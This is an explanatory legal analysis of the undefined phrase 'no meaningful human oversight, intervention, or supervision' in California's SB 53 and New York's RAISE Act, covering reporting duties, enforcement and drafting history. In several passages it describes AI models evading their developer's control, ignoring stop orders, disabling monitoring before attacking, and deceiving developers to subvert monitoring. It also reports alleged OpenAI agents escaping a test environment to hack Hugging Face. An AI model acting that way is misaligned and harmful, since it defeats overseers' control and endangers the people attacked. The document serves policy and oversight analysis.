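# "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision": how courts and regulators might read the phrase in California and New York AI law

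## The two laws, the clause and what depends on it

The phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" appears in two state laws on advanced artificial intelligence, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act). Both laws require companies that train the largest AI models to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. The phrase is part of the definition of a catastrophic risk, but neither legislature defined the phrase itself. It distinguishes cyberattacks and crimes that a model carries out more or less on its own from those in which people take a real part.

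California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law has applied since January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025). According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and then, on 27 March 2026, an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers. The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*, repealed the December text and replaced it with one that follows California's definitions almost word for word. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

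Both laws regulate frontier developers, meaning people or companies that train, or start to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred million billion billion), including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, and large developers have heavier duties. A business does not become a frontier developer merely by buying an AI product, as National Law Review (2026) notes in a guide to the New York act.

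### The definition of catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk, in these laws, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's own development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to very large harm. "Very large" means that more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or that property damage and losses come to more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, so a long run of separate small thefts does not qualify, whatever the total. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. In that single incident, a frontier model must be doing at least one of the following:

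- giving expert-level help in the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", where the conduct is either a cyberattack or something that would be, had a human done it, "murder, assault, extortion, or theft, including theft by false pretense" (the oversight clause);
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" (the evasion clause).

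The weapons item applies whether or not a human supervises the model. It covers a model that gives expert help with a nerve agent to a terrorist, however closely he directs the work. Cyberattacks and the other listed crimes fall within the definition only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision. If a criminal group used a frontier model to lock the records of several hospital chains, causing $2 billion in damage, the attack would fit this clause if a member gave the model its goal and then left it alone. It would not fit if he chose each target, read the model's plans and decided every step, even though the hospitals would lose the same amount. California and New York have thus left most AI-assisted crime to ordinary criminal law. How much human involvement takes a case out of the definition depends on the word "meaningful", and the legislatures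 did not say how to measure that.

The short list of crimes omits arson, kidnapping and criminal damage, although damage caused by a cyberattack is covered. The clause lists "cyberattack" separately from the crimes, and neither law defines the term.

Both laws exclude three things from the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer does not have to count the risk from information that a model outputs if the public can already get it, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. It also does not have to count harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Lawful activity of the federal government is excluded too, so an operation that a federal agency lawfully ran with a frontier model would not be a catastrophic risk even if nobody supervised the model.

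New York's oversight clause is identical to California's, but readers who rely on summaries may think otherwise. Mondaq's summary describes conduct "with no human oversight", which omits "meaningful", the word most of the argument is about. It also adds a condition to the evasion clause, that the model must evade control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". That condition is not in the evasion clause of S. 8828 or of its companion bill in the other chamber, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*. A second law-firm summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), also gives the clause without it. The Mondaq summary probably took the extra words from the act's definition of a critical safety incident, where they qualify deception by a model. In the evasion clause, they would make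 the definition of catastrophic risk circular.

The slip matters because the evasion clause has no qualifier. A model that escapes its user's control and does harm on the required scale falls within the definition even if a competent person was watching the whole time, so a developer cannot avoid the definition by showing that someone was supervising.

### Duties that use the definition

Neither law makes anyone liable for the harm itself. The references to murder and theft are hypothetical and serve to classify a model's conduct, so no prosecutor could charge a company or a person under them. A developer whose unsupervised model killed 60 people would face whatever criminal and tort law already provide. Both acts leave that law in place by stating that their duties are cumulative with those under other law. New York's adds that a large developer may still argue that another person or factor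 was responsible. So neither act makes meaningful oversight a defence to a negligence claim, or its absence proof of negligence.

The phrase affects how far a set of publishing and reporting duties extends. The most general duty requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. This document sets out how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks: the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, the mitigations, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), and the response to incidents. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

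Here the oversight clause applies before any incident, so the developer has to foresee how its customers and its own staff will use the model. Much of that use now involves AI agents, which are systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with some freedom to choose the steps. If the developer treats a click of approval by a customer's employee as meaningful oversight, much agent activity falls outside the part of its framework that deals with cyberattacks and crimes; otherwise, that activity remains covered. The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, and both laws expressly include the risk that a model circumvents "oversight mechanisms" in that requirement.

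Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. In all these documents, the company is the first to apply the oversight clause, so officials see only what it judged to be within the definition.

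Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, and forbid large developers from misleading others about compliance with their own frameworks. They exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Because the phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" is undefined, this exemption leaves room for some mistaken readings of it. For example, a developer might announce that its product poses no catastrophic risk of cyberattack because a person approves every action. It may be wrong about the law and still avoid a penalty if its reading was honest and reasonable. Neither law has a matching exemption for failing to report an incident.

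Of the two acts, only California's protects whistleblowers. SB 53 repeats its definition of catastrophic risk, including the oversight clause, in the Labor Code. That version refers to any foundation model, so an employee of a frontier developer may report concerns about a model below the 10^26 threshold. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Because reasonable cause does not require certainty, an engineer who believes that a sign-off nobody reads is not meaningful oversight should not have to prove she is right to keep the protection.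 If the developer punishes her and she shows that her disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

New York's legislature dropped whistleblower protection and third-party audits from earlier drafts of its AI safety law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Attorney General Letitia James has nevertheless invited AI workers to file confidential complaints through her office's portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

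The duty to report critical safety incidents falls on every frontier developer, large or not. Both laws list the same four kinds:

- unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

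The oversight clause is directly relevant to harm from a materialized catastrophic risk and indirectly relevant to deception. It is irrelevant to injuries that result from stolen weights or loss of control, because one injured person is enough in those cases, whether or not the oversight was meaningful.

On the most natural reading, the size threshold also applies to a materialized catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage, so it has materialized only when harm on that scale has occurred. If an agent breaks into one company's servers with no human watching and does a few million dollars' worth of damage, the incident may fit the wording of the oversight clause and still not be reportable as a materialized catastrophic risk. A broader reading is possible, on which the harm need only come from an incident that threatened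 a catastrophe. SB 53 does direct courts to construe it liberally, but this reading stretches the definition.

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York gives it 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. A developer might know everything its agents did and still mistakenly believe that a person's nominal approval kept the case outside the oversight clause. Neither law settles whether the reporting period runs during such a mistake, though New York's reasonable-belief test makes it harder for a developer to justify waiting.

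| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | within 15 days of discovery | within 72 hours of a determination or of facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | the same |
| Summaries on internal use (large developers) | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the state office agrees to |
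| Civil penalty (large developers) | up to $1 million per violation | up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who sues for it | Attorney General only | Attorney General |
| State's first anonymized report on incidents | from 1 January 2027 | from 1 January 2028 |

Both penalty provisions apply only to large frontier developers, which can be penalized for failing to publish or transmit a required document, making misleading statements, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with their own frameworks. The penalties are modest, since a million dollars is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but face no civil penalty under these provisions for failing to do so. New York has a separate penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, for failing to file a registration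 statement or to correct false information in one.

Private parties have few ways to enforce either law. The RAISE Act states that it creates no private right of action. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, and only employees who suffer retaliation can sue under it themselves. A hospital that lost its records to an unsupervised agent would therefore have to sue under some other law that does not contain the oversight clause.

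### Who can settle the meaning

California gave no agency the power to define the phrase by regulation. Under SB 53, its Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, may make rules only to designate federal laws or guidance documents on incident reporting that are substantially equivalent to the state's requirements or stricter. A developer may then comply with the federal standard instead. If a designated standard described autonomous attacks differently, it could change which incidents developers must report in practice, but it would not change the definition of catastrophic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027. This remit does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

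By contrast, section 1429 of New York's amended act authorizes the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), to adopt rules that implement the act "as needed". The office may also consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. DIGIT could issue a rule defining when approval by a person counts as oversight, or a list of examples. Such a rule would bind developers in New York, though it could be challenged in court if it strayed from the statute. It would not bind a California judge, who might still find it useful because the two clauses have the same wording.

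Developers will be the first to interpret the phrase. When they report a critical safety incident in either state, they must explain why it qualifies as one, and for an autonomous cyberattack that explanation must include a view on human oversight. The public will not see these explanations, because both acts exempt incident reports from public-records laws. Frameworks are public, however, and a large developer that breaks its own framework is liable to a penalty. If a company wrote its view of meaningful oversight into its framework, the Attorney General could enforce that standard against it, which may be a reason to expect vague drafting.

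The attorneys general decide which cases to bring, and judges decide what the words mean. Disputes are likely to settle before a court rules, given the good-faith exemption, the modest penalties and the small number of covered companies. Either legislature could also amend the definition.

### The position in December 2026

No court or agency has publicly interpreted the phrase yet. California's law is less than a year old, and New York's is not yet in force.

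New York's preparations are further advanced. DIGIT opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large frontier developers must register by 1 January. The summaries on internal use are due 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter under DFS guidance, according to National Law Review. The guidance covers filing and doesn't change the definitions. Governor Hochul has also launched a research center at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Those reviews could be the first time a state body comments on how a developer has understood the oversight clause. Hochul has said she will explore ways to build on the act, as WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register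 With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September, but neither she nor DIGIT has publicly proposed a definition.

On 17 November James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which is still hiring and will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the unit is in the Economic Justice Division and will also lend technical expertise to the office's other investigations. That expertise matters here because showing who supervised an agent, and how closely, depends largely on technical evidence.

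California has brought the first large case, though apparently not under SB 53. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI because its agents had escaped a test environment in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the claims are public nuisance and violation of the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute on business practices. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Neither news report mentions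 a claim under SB 53.

Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI tested dangerous models "without proper oversight". "Oversight" here refers to the care that a company owes the public, so a judge could find that OpenAI supervised its tests badly without deciding whether the agents acted with no meaningful human oversight. CBS News reports that Bonta also accuses the company of assuring the public of strict controls and constant oversight. That claim resembles one under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, although he seems to have brought it under older law. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has worked openly to understand and correct the behavior.

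The dispute over evidence may matter as much as the claims. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses the company in its complaint of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Any finding about the quality of human supervision would require internal records showing who was on duty, what they saw and what they could have stopped.

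Other attorneys general have so far done the same. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that a few states have filed or are considering actions over intrusions by AI agents, generally relying on broad consumer protection laws. These laws are easier to use because they have no casualty threshold or oversight clause. California enacted a group of new AI laws in 2026, but there is no known amendment to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

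The Paypers reports that a third statute, Illinois's SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 with requirements similar to California's and New York's, plus independent safety compliance audits. Its comparison does not quote the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk, so it is unclear from that report whether the definition includes the oversight clause. If it does, outside auditors could have to apply the phrase routinely, well before any judge does. Crowell & Moring regard the three laws together as a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting.

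Federal law could still displace all of these laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). The order led to an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, which plans to challenge state laws on interstate commerce and First Amendment grounds. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* points out that an executive order does not have the preemptive weight of an act of Congress. Soon after New York's first signing, the consultancy ML Strategies found no public sign that the task force had begun enforcement actions, and no suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act has become public since. According to Crowell & Moring, the congressional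 majorities elected in November 2026 have promised federal legislation on AI. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, and if a court strikes down one provision, the rest remains in force.

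## Reading the clause word by word

A judge applying the oversight clause would begin with its words. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held in *Majewski v. Broadalbin-Perth Central School District* (1998) that the text is the clearest indicator of what a legislature intended. California's Supreme Court likewise told courts in *Dyna-Med v. Fair Employment and Housing Commission* (1987) to give words their usual, ordinary import. The two states differ slightly on when to look beyond the text. Under *Day v. City of Fontana* (2001), California courts turn to purpose and drafting history when the words allow more than one reasonable meaning. New York's Court of Appeals said in *Riley v. County of Broome* (2000) that legislative history deserves attention even where the words are clear.

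Judges in both states would read the same words, because Governor Hochul opened negotiations on the RAISE Act with a proposal that copied SB 53 nearly verbatim, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got* (2025). New York borrowed the phrase before any court had interpreted it, so it came without a settled judicial meaning.

### The dictionary senses

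When a statute leaves a common word undefined, the highest courts in both states consult dictionaries. The California Supreme Court approved the practice in *Wasatch Property Management v. Degrate* (2005), and the New York Court of Appeals called dictionary definitions "useful guideposts" in *Rosner v. Metropolitan Property and Liability Insurance* (2001).

Merriam-Webster gives "oversight" two senses that fit here, "watchful and responsible care" and supervision by a regulator. Oversight can be passive, since a person who watches a screen attentively without touching the keyboard is still overseeing. It can also be retrospective, as when a congressional committee holds hearings on what an agency did last year. A developer that can show little human involvement will therefore rely on this word.

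"Intervention" requires an act, so someone who could have stepped in but didn't has not intervened. To intervene is to come in so as to hinder or change something. A person can do that between stages of a long operation, but not after the conduct has ended. Starting a machine does not normally count as intervening in what it then does.

"Supervision" falls between "oversight" and "intervention". Merriam-Webster's definition includes "critical watching and directing", which implies responsibility for how the work goes. A probation officer may see the people she supervises once a month, so supervision need not be constant, but it is hard to supervise work that is already finished.

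"Human" excludes a second AI model that checks the first, however good it is. Elsewhere both acts refer to a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", a phrase that omits "human" and easily covers automated monitors. When a legislature uses different words in the same connection, courts presume that it means different things. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Briggs v. Eden Council for Hope and Opportunity* (1999), and the New York Court of Appeals applied it in *Albano v. Kirby* (1975). Under this rule, an automated monitor would be an oversight mechanism but would not provide human oversight, at least until it alerts a person. Both acts also use "monitoring" in defining a critical safety incident, which gives some support to reading "oversight" as more than collecting data about a model.

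"Meaningful" is the least precise of the five words. It can mean significant, or simply having some purpose. In *Dyna-Med*, the California Supreme Court told courts to give significance to every word where they can. If any human involvement at all were enough, "meaningful" would add nothing, so there must be some human involvement, such as clicking a button, that does not count.

### Whether all three must be missing

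In ordinary English, as in formal logic, "no A, B, or C" means that all three are absent. A cabin with no gas, electricity, or running water lacks all three, and the description stops being true if the owner installs running water. On this reading, any one of meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision is enough to take the conduct outside the clause.

In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court interpreted a sentencing law that gave relief to a defendant who "does not have" three kinds of criminal history, joined by "and". The majority held that the defendant must lack all three, partly because denying relief only to defendants with all three would have made one item redundant. The oversight clause uses "or", which leaves much less room for argument.

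The result favors developers. Suppose an agent breaks into 300 companies over a weekend. Nobody is watching it, but on Saturday night an operator answers an alert, reads the agent's plan and takes a dozen hospitals off the target list. There was almost no oversight and no supervision, but the operator deliberately intervened once. If that intervention was meaningful, the attack is outside the clause. A state suing over an unreported incident would have to show that meaningful oversight, intervention and supervision were all absent, while the developer would need to establish only one of them. A court could soften this by dividing the conduct and considering the other companies separately, but the definition does not specify how much activity counts as a single piece of "conduct".

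A court could instead read the three nouns as one idea, roughly that nobody was really in charge. Lawyers often string near-synonyms together, as in "null and void", and dictionaries define oversight partly as supervision. The California Supreme Court held in *People v. Cruz* (1996) that the rule against redundant words is only a guide and cannot defeat legislative intent. On this reading, the judge would look at the weekend as a whole, and the operator's one decision on Saturday night would be one fact among many. SB 53's instruction to construe it liberally gives this reading some support in California.

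Treating the three terms as a single standard is still the weaker reading. In *Leader v. Maroney, Ponzini & Spencer* (2001), the Court of Appeals considered a rule that let judges extend a deadline "upon good cause shown or in the interest of justice". The two phrases overlap heavily, but the court treated them as separate standards because the legislature had joined them with "or". Oversight, intervention and supervision are at least as easy to tell apart.

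The choice matters less because courts can reach much the same result by interpreting "meaningful". For example, an analyst might understand everything an agent is doing but be unable to stop it or reach anyone who can. A court that reads the nouns as one idea would find that nobody was in charge. A court that reads them separately could reach the same result by holding that watching without any power to act is not meaningful oversight.

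This analysis assumes that "meaningful" and "human" modify all three nouns. A reader could argue that they modify only "oversight", so that any intervention would be enough, even one by an automated filter. The California Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument in *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance* (2003), which concerned a policy covering "direct physical loss of or damage to" property. The court reasoned that most readers expect an adjective at the start of a series to apply to every item in it. The text in that case was a contract, but the grammar is the same. New York's first RAISE Act also supports the broader reading, since it put "meaningful" directly before "human intervention".

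### Whose oversight, of what, when and how much

The clause refers to human oversight but does not say who the human must be. The evasion clause, one line below, names the model's "frontier developer or user", so the drafters could have used the same limit here. The human might be an employee of the developer who watches traffic to its models, an engineer at a customer, or perhaps the criminal who set the model to work. The 2025 espionage campaign raises the question of whether a criminal's oversight counts.

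On a literal reading, even the victim could be the human who intervenes. A hospital technician who notices an intrusion and pulls a server off the network has meaningfully intervened in the model's conduct, so the attack would fall outside the definition. Courts reject literal readings that lead to absurd results the legislature did not intend, as the California Supreme Court held in *Younger v. Superior Court* (1978) and the New York Court of Appeals held in *People v. Garson* (2006).

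Reading the list together leads to the same answer. In *State v. Mobil Oil* (1976), the Court of Appeals held that the loose word "arrangement" in an antitrust law required mutual commitment, as did the words listed beside it, "contract", "agreement" and "combination". In *Moore v. California State Board of Accountancy* (1992), the California Supreme Court described this method as narrowing a listed item when its broad sense would make it markedly unlike the rest. Oversight and supervision both imply some authority over the one doing the work. Intervention should therefore mean someone with authority over the model stepping in, and the technician lacks that authority.

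The phrase also leaves open what a person must oversee. A person can oversee the model, by testing it and setting its limits before release; the task, by choosing the goal and checking progress; or the single act, for example by reviewing a command to delete a database before it runs. The grammar helps rule out the broadest reading, since the phrase describes "engaging in conduct" and the oversight has to reach that conduct. If testing the model in general were enough, any company with a safety team would have meaningful oversight of everything its models did, and the clause would hardly ever apply. The wording leaves unclear whether a person must look at the individual act or only at the task it belongs to.

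The phrase "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight" describes the model while it is acting, which favors counting oversight that happens at the same time. Approval in advance could reasonably count if the person approved something close to what then happened. Review afterwards has the weakest case, because only one of the three nouns fits it, and only in its institutional sense. In a campaign of many steps, though, reviewing the logs of earlier steps may amount to supervising later ones.

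The hardest question is how much human involvement is enough. A court could ask whether the person had the knowledge, time and authority to change the outcome, or whether she actually formed a judgment. An engineer who can stop an agent but ignores it all night would pass the first test and fail the second.

Statutory purpose favors looking at substance in either case. The findings in the New York State Legislature's S. 8828 call for "timely and accurate information" from developers and describe incident reports as the way for government to learn of dangerous capabilities as they emerge. If approving an action without reading it took an attack out of the definition, the state would not receive such reports. The same findings call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which supports taking the clause seriously but gives a judge no way to measure how much attention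 is enough.

### A test that mostly looks forward

The examples so far apply the clause to past events, but it is more often applied to possible future ones. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk", so a developer writing its framework or assessing a new model has to ask whether the model might carry out an attack without meaningful human oversight.

This means the clause covers more before an event than after one. An agent product might pause for approval before each risky step but let customers turn the pauses off. If one customer in ten does so, unsupervised use is plainly foreseeable, and the developer cannot leave autonomous attacks out of its assessment just because the other nine keep the pauses on. The same holds if customers keep the pauses on but predictably stop reading what they approve. After an incident, however, the clause applies only to the facts of that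 incident. It would not cover an attack that happened under close supervision, even though the developer was right to plan for an unsupervised one.

The clause applies to actual events mainly through the duty to report harm that results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk must by definition be "foreseeable", so foreseeability matters again here. A developer could argue that its model escaped supervision in a way nobody could have predicted, and therefore that no catastrophic risk, as defined, materialized. That argument would probably fail if the type of event was foreseeable and only the details were new, since the statute itself lists autonomous cyberattack as a risk.

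### What the evasion clause adds

The evasion clause has no list of crimes and no condition about supervision, so it covers some conduct that the oversight clause does not. Suppose a model that balances the load on a power grid ignores repeated orders to stop, and more than 50 people die in the resulting blackout. The evasion clause would apply, but the oversight clause probably would not, because a malfunction is not murder, there may have been no cyberattack, and the operators were at their desks throughout, trying to intervene.

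Conversely, a model can act without oversight and without evading anyone. If a gang tells an agent to extort money from banks, and the agent does so unsupervised for a week, it is obeying its user. If the gang runs its own copy of the model, there may be no developer control left to evade. Only the oversight clause covers that case. The two clauses overlap when a model disables its monitoring and then attacks, and a developer would have to plan for or report such an event under either one.

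The words "developer or user" could be read too broadly, because many criminals get a model to help them by tricking it into ignoring its developer's restrictions. If that counted as the model evading the developer's control, the evasion clause would bring an attack that a criminal directed at every step back into the definition, and the oversight condition on cyberattacks would lose most of its effect. The rule that every word should have effect weighs against this reading. So does the verb, since the model must do the evading, and in these cases a person uses the model to evade the developer's rules.

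### Earlier wordings as evidence

The phrase went through several versions in California and New York before its wording was final. California's first version was in SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

| Text | Words on human involvement | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "autonomously engaging in conduct" | separate item, no oversight condition |
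| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | separate item, no oversight condition |
| RAISE Act, March 2025 | "limited human intervention" | no separate item |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | "no meaningful human intervention" | no separate item |
| SB 53, July 2025 | "limited human intervention" | separate item, no oversight condition |
| SB 53, September 2025, and RAISE Act, 2026 | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | oversight condition applies |

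The June 2024 wording comes from a committee summary, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), and the August wording comes from the enrolled bill, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The New York State Senate's first print of the RAISE Act had "limited", and the later print, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), replaced it with "no meaningful". The July 2025 wording of SB 53 also comes from a committee restatement, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The enacted phrase appears to combine SB 1047's three nouns with New York's "no meaningful", although the bills do not show where the drafters found it.

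The change from "limited" to "no meaningful" affects which cases the clause covers. An engineer who carefully reads every twentieth action of an agent and can stop it at any time has limited involvement, so the July 2025 draft would have covered the agent's crimes. Her involvement is hard to describe as "no meaningful" involvement, so the enacted clause probably does not cover them. A clerk who approves 400 actions an hour without reading them also has limited involvement, but it is arguably meaningless too, so both versions cover his case. A clause that said only "no human intervention" would not have covered the clerk's case, because his clicks would count as intervention.

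Replacing "limited" with "no meaningful" also changed the logic of the list. "Limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" can describe a case in which only one of the three is limited. Under the new wording, all three must be absent in any meaningful form, so a developer can avoid the clause by showing just one of them.

California courts give this kind of evidence real weight when it comes from the same bill. *Kaufman & Broad Communities v. Performance Plastering* (2005) lists committee analyses and successive versions of a bill among the documents that count as legislative history. In *Rich v. State Board of Optometry* (1965), the Court of Appeal found it most persuasive that a legislature had dropped a provision from a bill before passing it. A judge should therefore be slow to read the enacted clause as if it still said "limited". SB 1047 is weaker evidence because it came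 from an earlier session and never became law, and the court in *Dyna-Med* warned that unpassed bills have little value as signs of intent.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 11 September 2025, explains the changes only briefly. It reports that recent amendments narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including by "narrowing and refining various definitions" and folding the old term "dangerous capabilities" into catastrophic risk. It does not single out the oversight phrase. Moving cyberattacks under the oversight condition did narrow the definition, because the July draft had covered any model able to "conduct or assist in" one, with or without a person in charge. The drafters' changes to this part of the definition all point towards more autonomous conduct, and a court would have trouble ignoring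 that.

Two earlier bills, SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, support the opposite reading. Each had a separate category of incident for a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The drafters thus distinguished between acting without a request and acting with little human oversight. This suggests that a user's request does not by itself amount to oversight, so a model can do exactly what someone asked and still be unsupervised. The inference would be stronger if either enacted law had kept the category.

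New York's first act also had a rule on causation that its replacement lacks. It attributed harm by an "intervening human actor" to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm and the actor's conduct was foreseeable and preventable. That rule dealt with people who cause harm, while the phrase "no meaningful human intervention" dealt with people who might restrain or steer the model. A developer who now argues that a criminal's part in an attack is "intervention" under the clause confuses the two.

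Two contemporary bills give further hints about the phrase's meaning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also analyzed SB 833, a 2025 bill on critical infrastructure, whose author described human oversight as "putting a human in the loop". That implies a person who takes part before the system acts. A New York State Senate bill on high-risk AI describes autonomous weapons that can cause harm "without meaningful human intervention". This is close to the wording of the debate about such weapons, in which people had used "meaningful" in this way for a decade.

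### How law firms and developers restate it

Few people outside a legal department will read the statutory text, so summaries matter. Some, such as Davis Wright Tremaine's, quote the clause exactly, but others change its meaning, apparently by accident.

Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) shortens the clause to cyberattacks or serious crimes without "meaningful human oversight". Without "intervention" and "supervision", a reader might conclude that the clause covers a company whose staff never watch an agent but do step in when it matters. The same summary reduces the third item to "evading developer control", which leaves out a model that escapes its user while its developer can still shut it down. Mondaq omits "meaningful", which makes the clause too narrow, because under "no human oversight" any approval click would take an attack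 out of the definition.

Commentators also misstated the earlier bills. Inside Global Tech rendered SB 1047's phrase as "unsupervised acts", which turns limited supervision into none and shows a lawyer instinctively treating the three nouns as one idea. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) attributed "limited human intervention" to the bill lawmakers passed in June 2025, but the words came from the superseded print. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* described acts without meaningful human intervention "or" help with a foreseeable crime. The bill required that the model act without meaningful intervention *and* that its conduct be criminal, so the paraphrase would have covered much harmless automation.

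None of these summaries has legal force, but in a dispute over a misleading statement, a developer might cite its lawyers' wording as evidence of good faith. The developer would still have to show that relying on a summary was reasonable when the statute is public and its definition of catastrophic risk fits on a page.

Developers' own documents tend to describe capabilities and do not follow the clause's wording. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which predates SB 53, sets its highest cyber threshold at a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention", or can plan and execute new kinds of attack when given only a high-level goal. Under the second alternative, a model still counts as autonomous when a person supplies only the goal, which agrees with the better reading of the statute. When Anthropic announced its framework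 for California's law in December 2025, it listed "cyber offense" among the risks it assesses, with no condition about oversight. A framework that also covers human-directed attacks goes further than the definition requires. Since a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, the broader wording may matter more in practice than the statute's.

### Whether the phrase is too vague to enforce

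The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI at the expense* objected that the first RAISE Act never specified what makes a risk "unreasonable", which left the decision to officials. That phrase has been removed, but the objection applies easily to "meaningful", since a company cannot look up how many minutes of attention make oversight meaningful. Constitutional due process requires a law to give fair notice of what it requires and not to leave enforcement to an official's whim.

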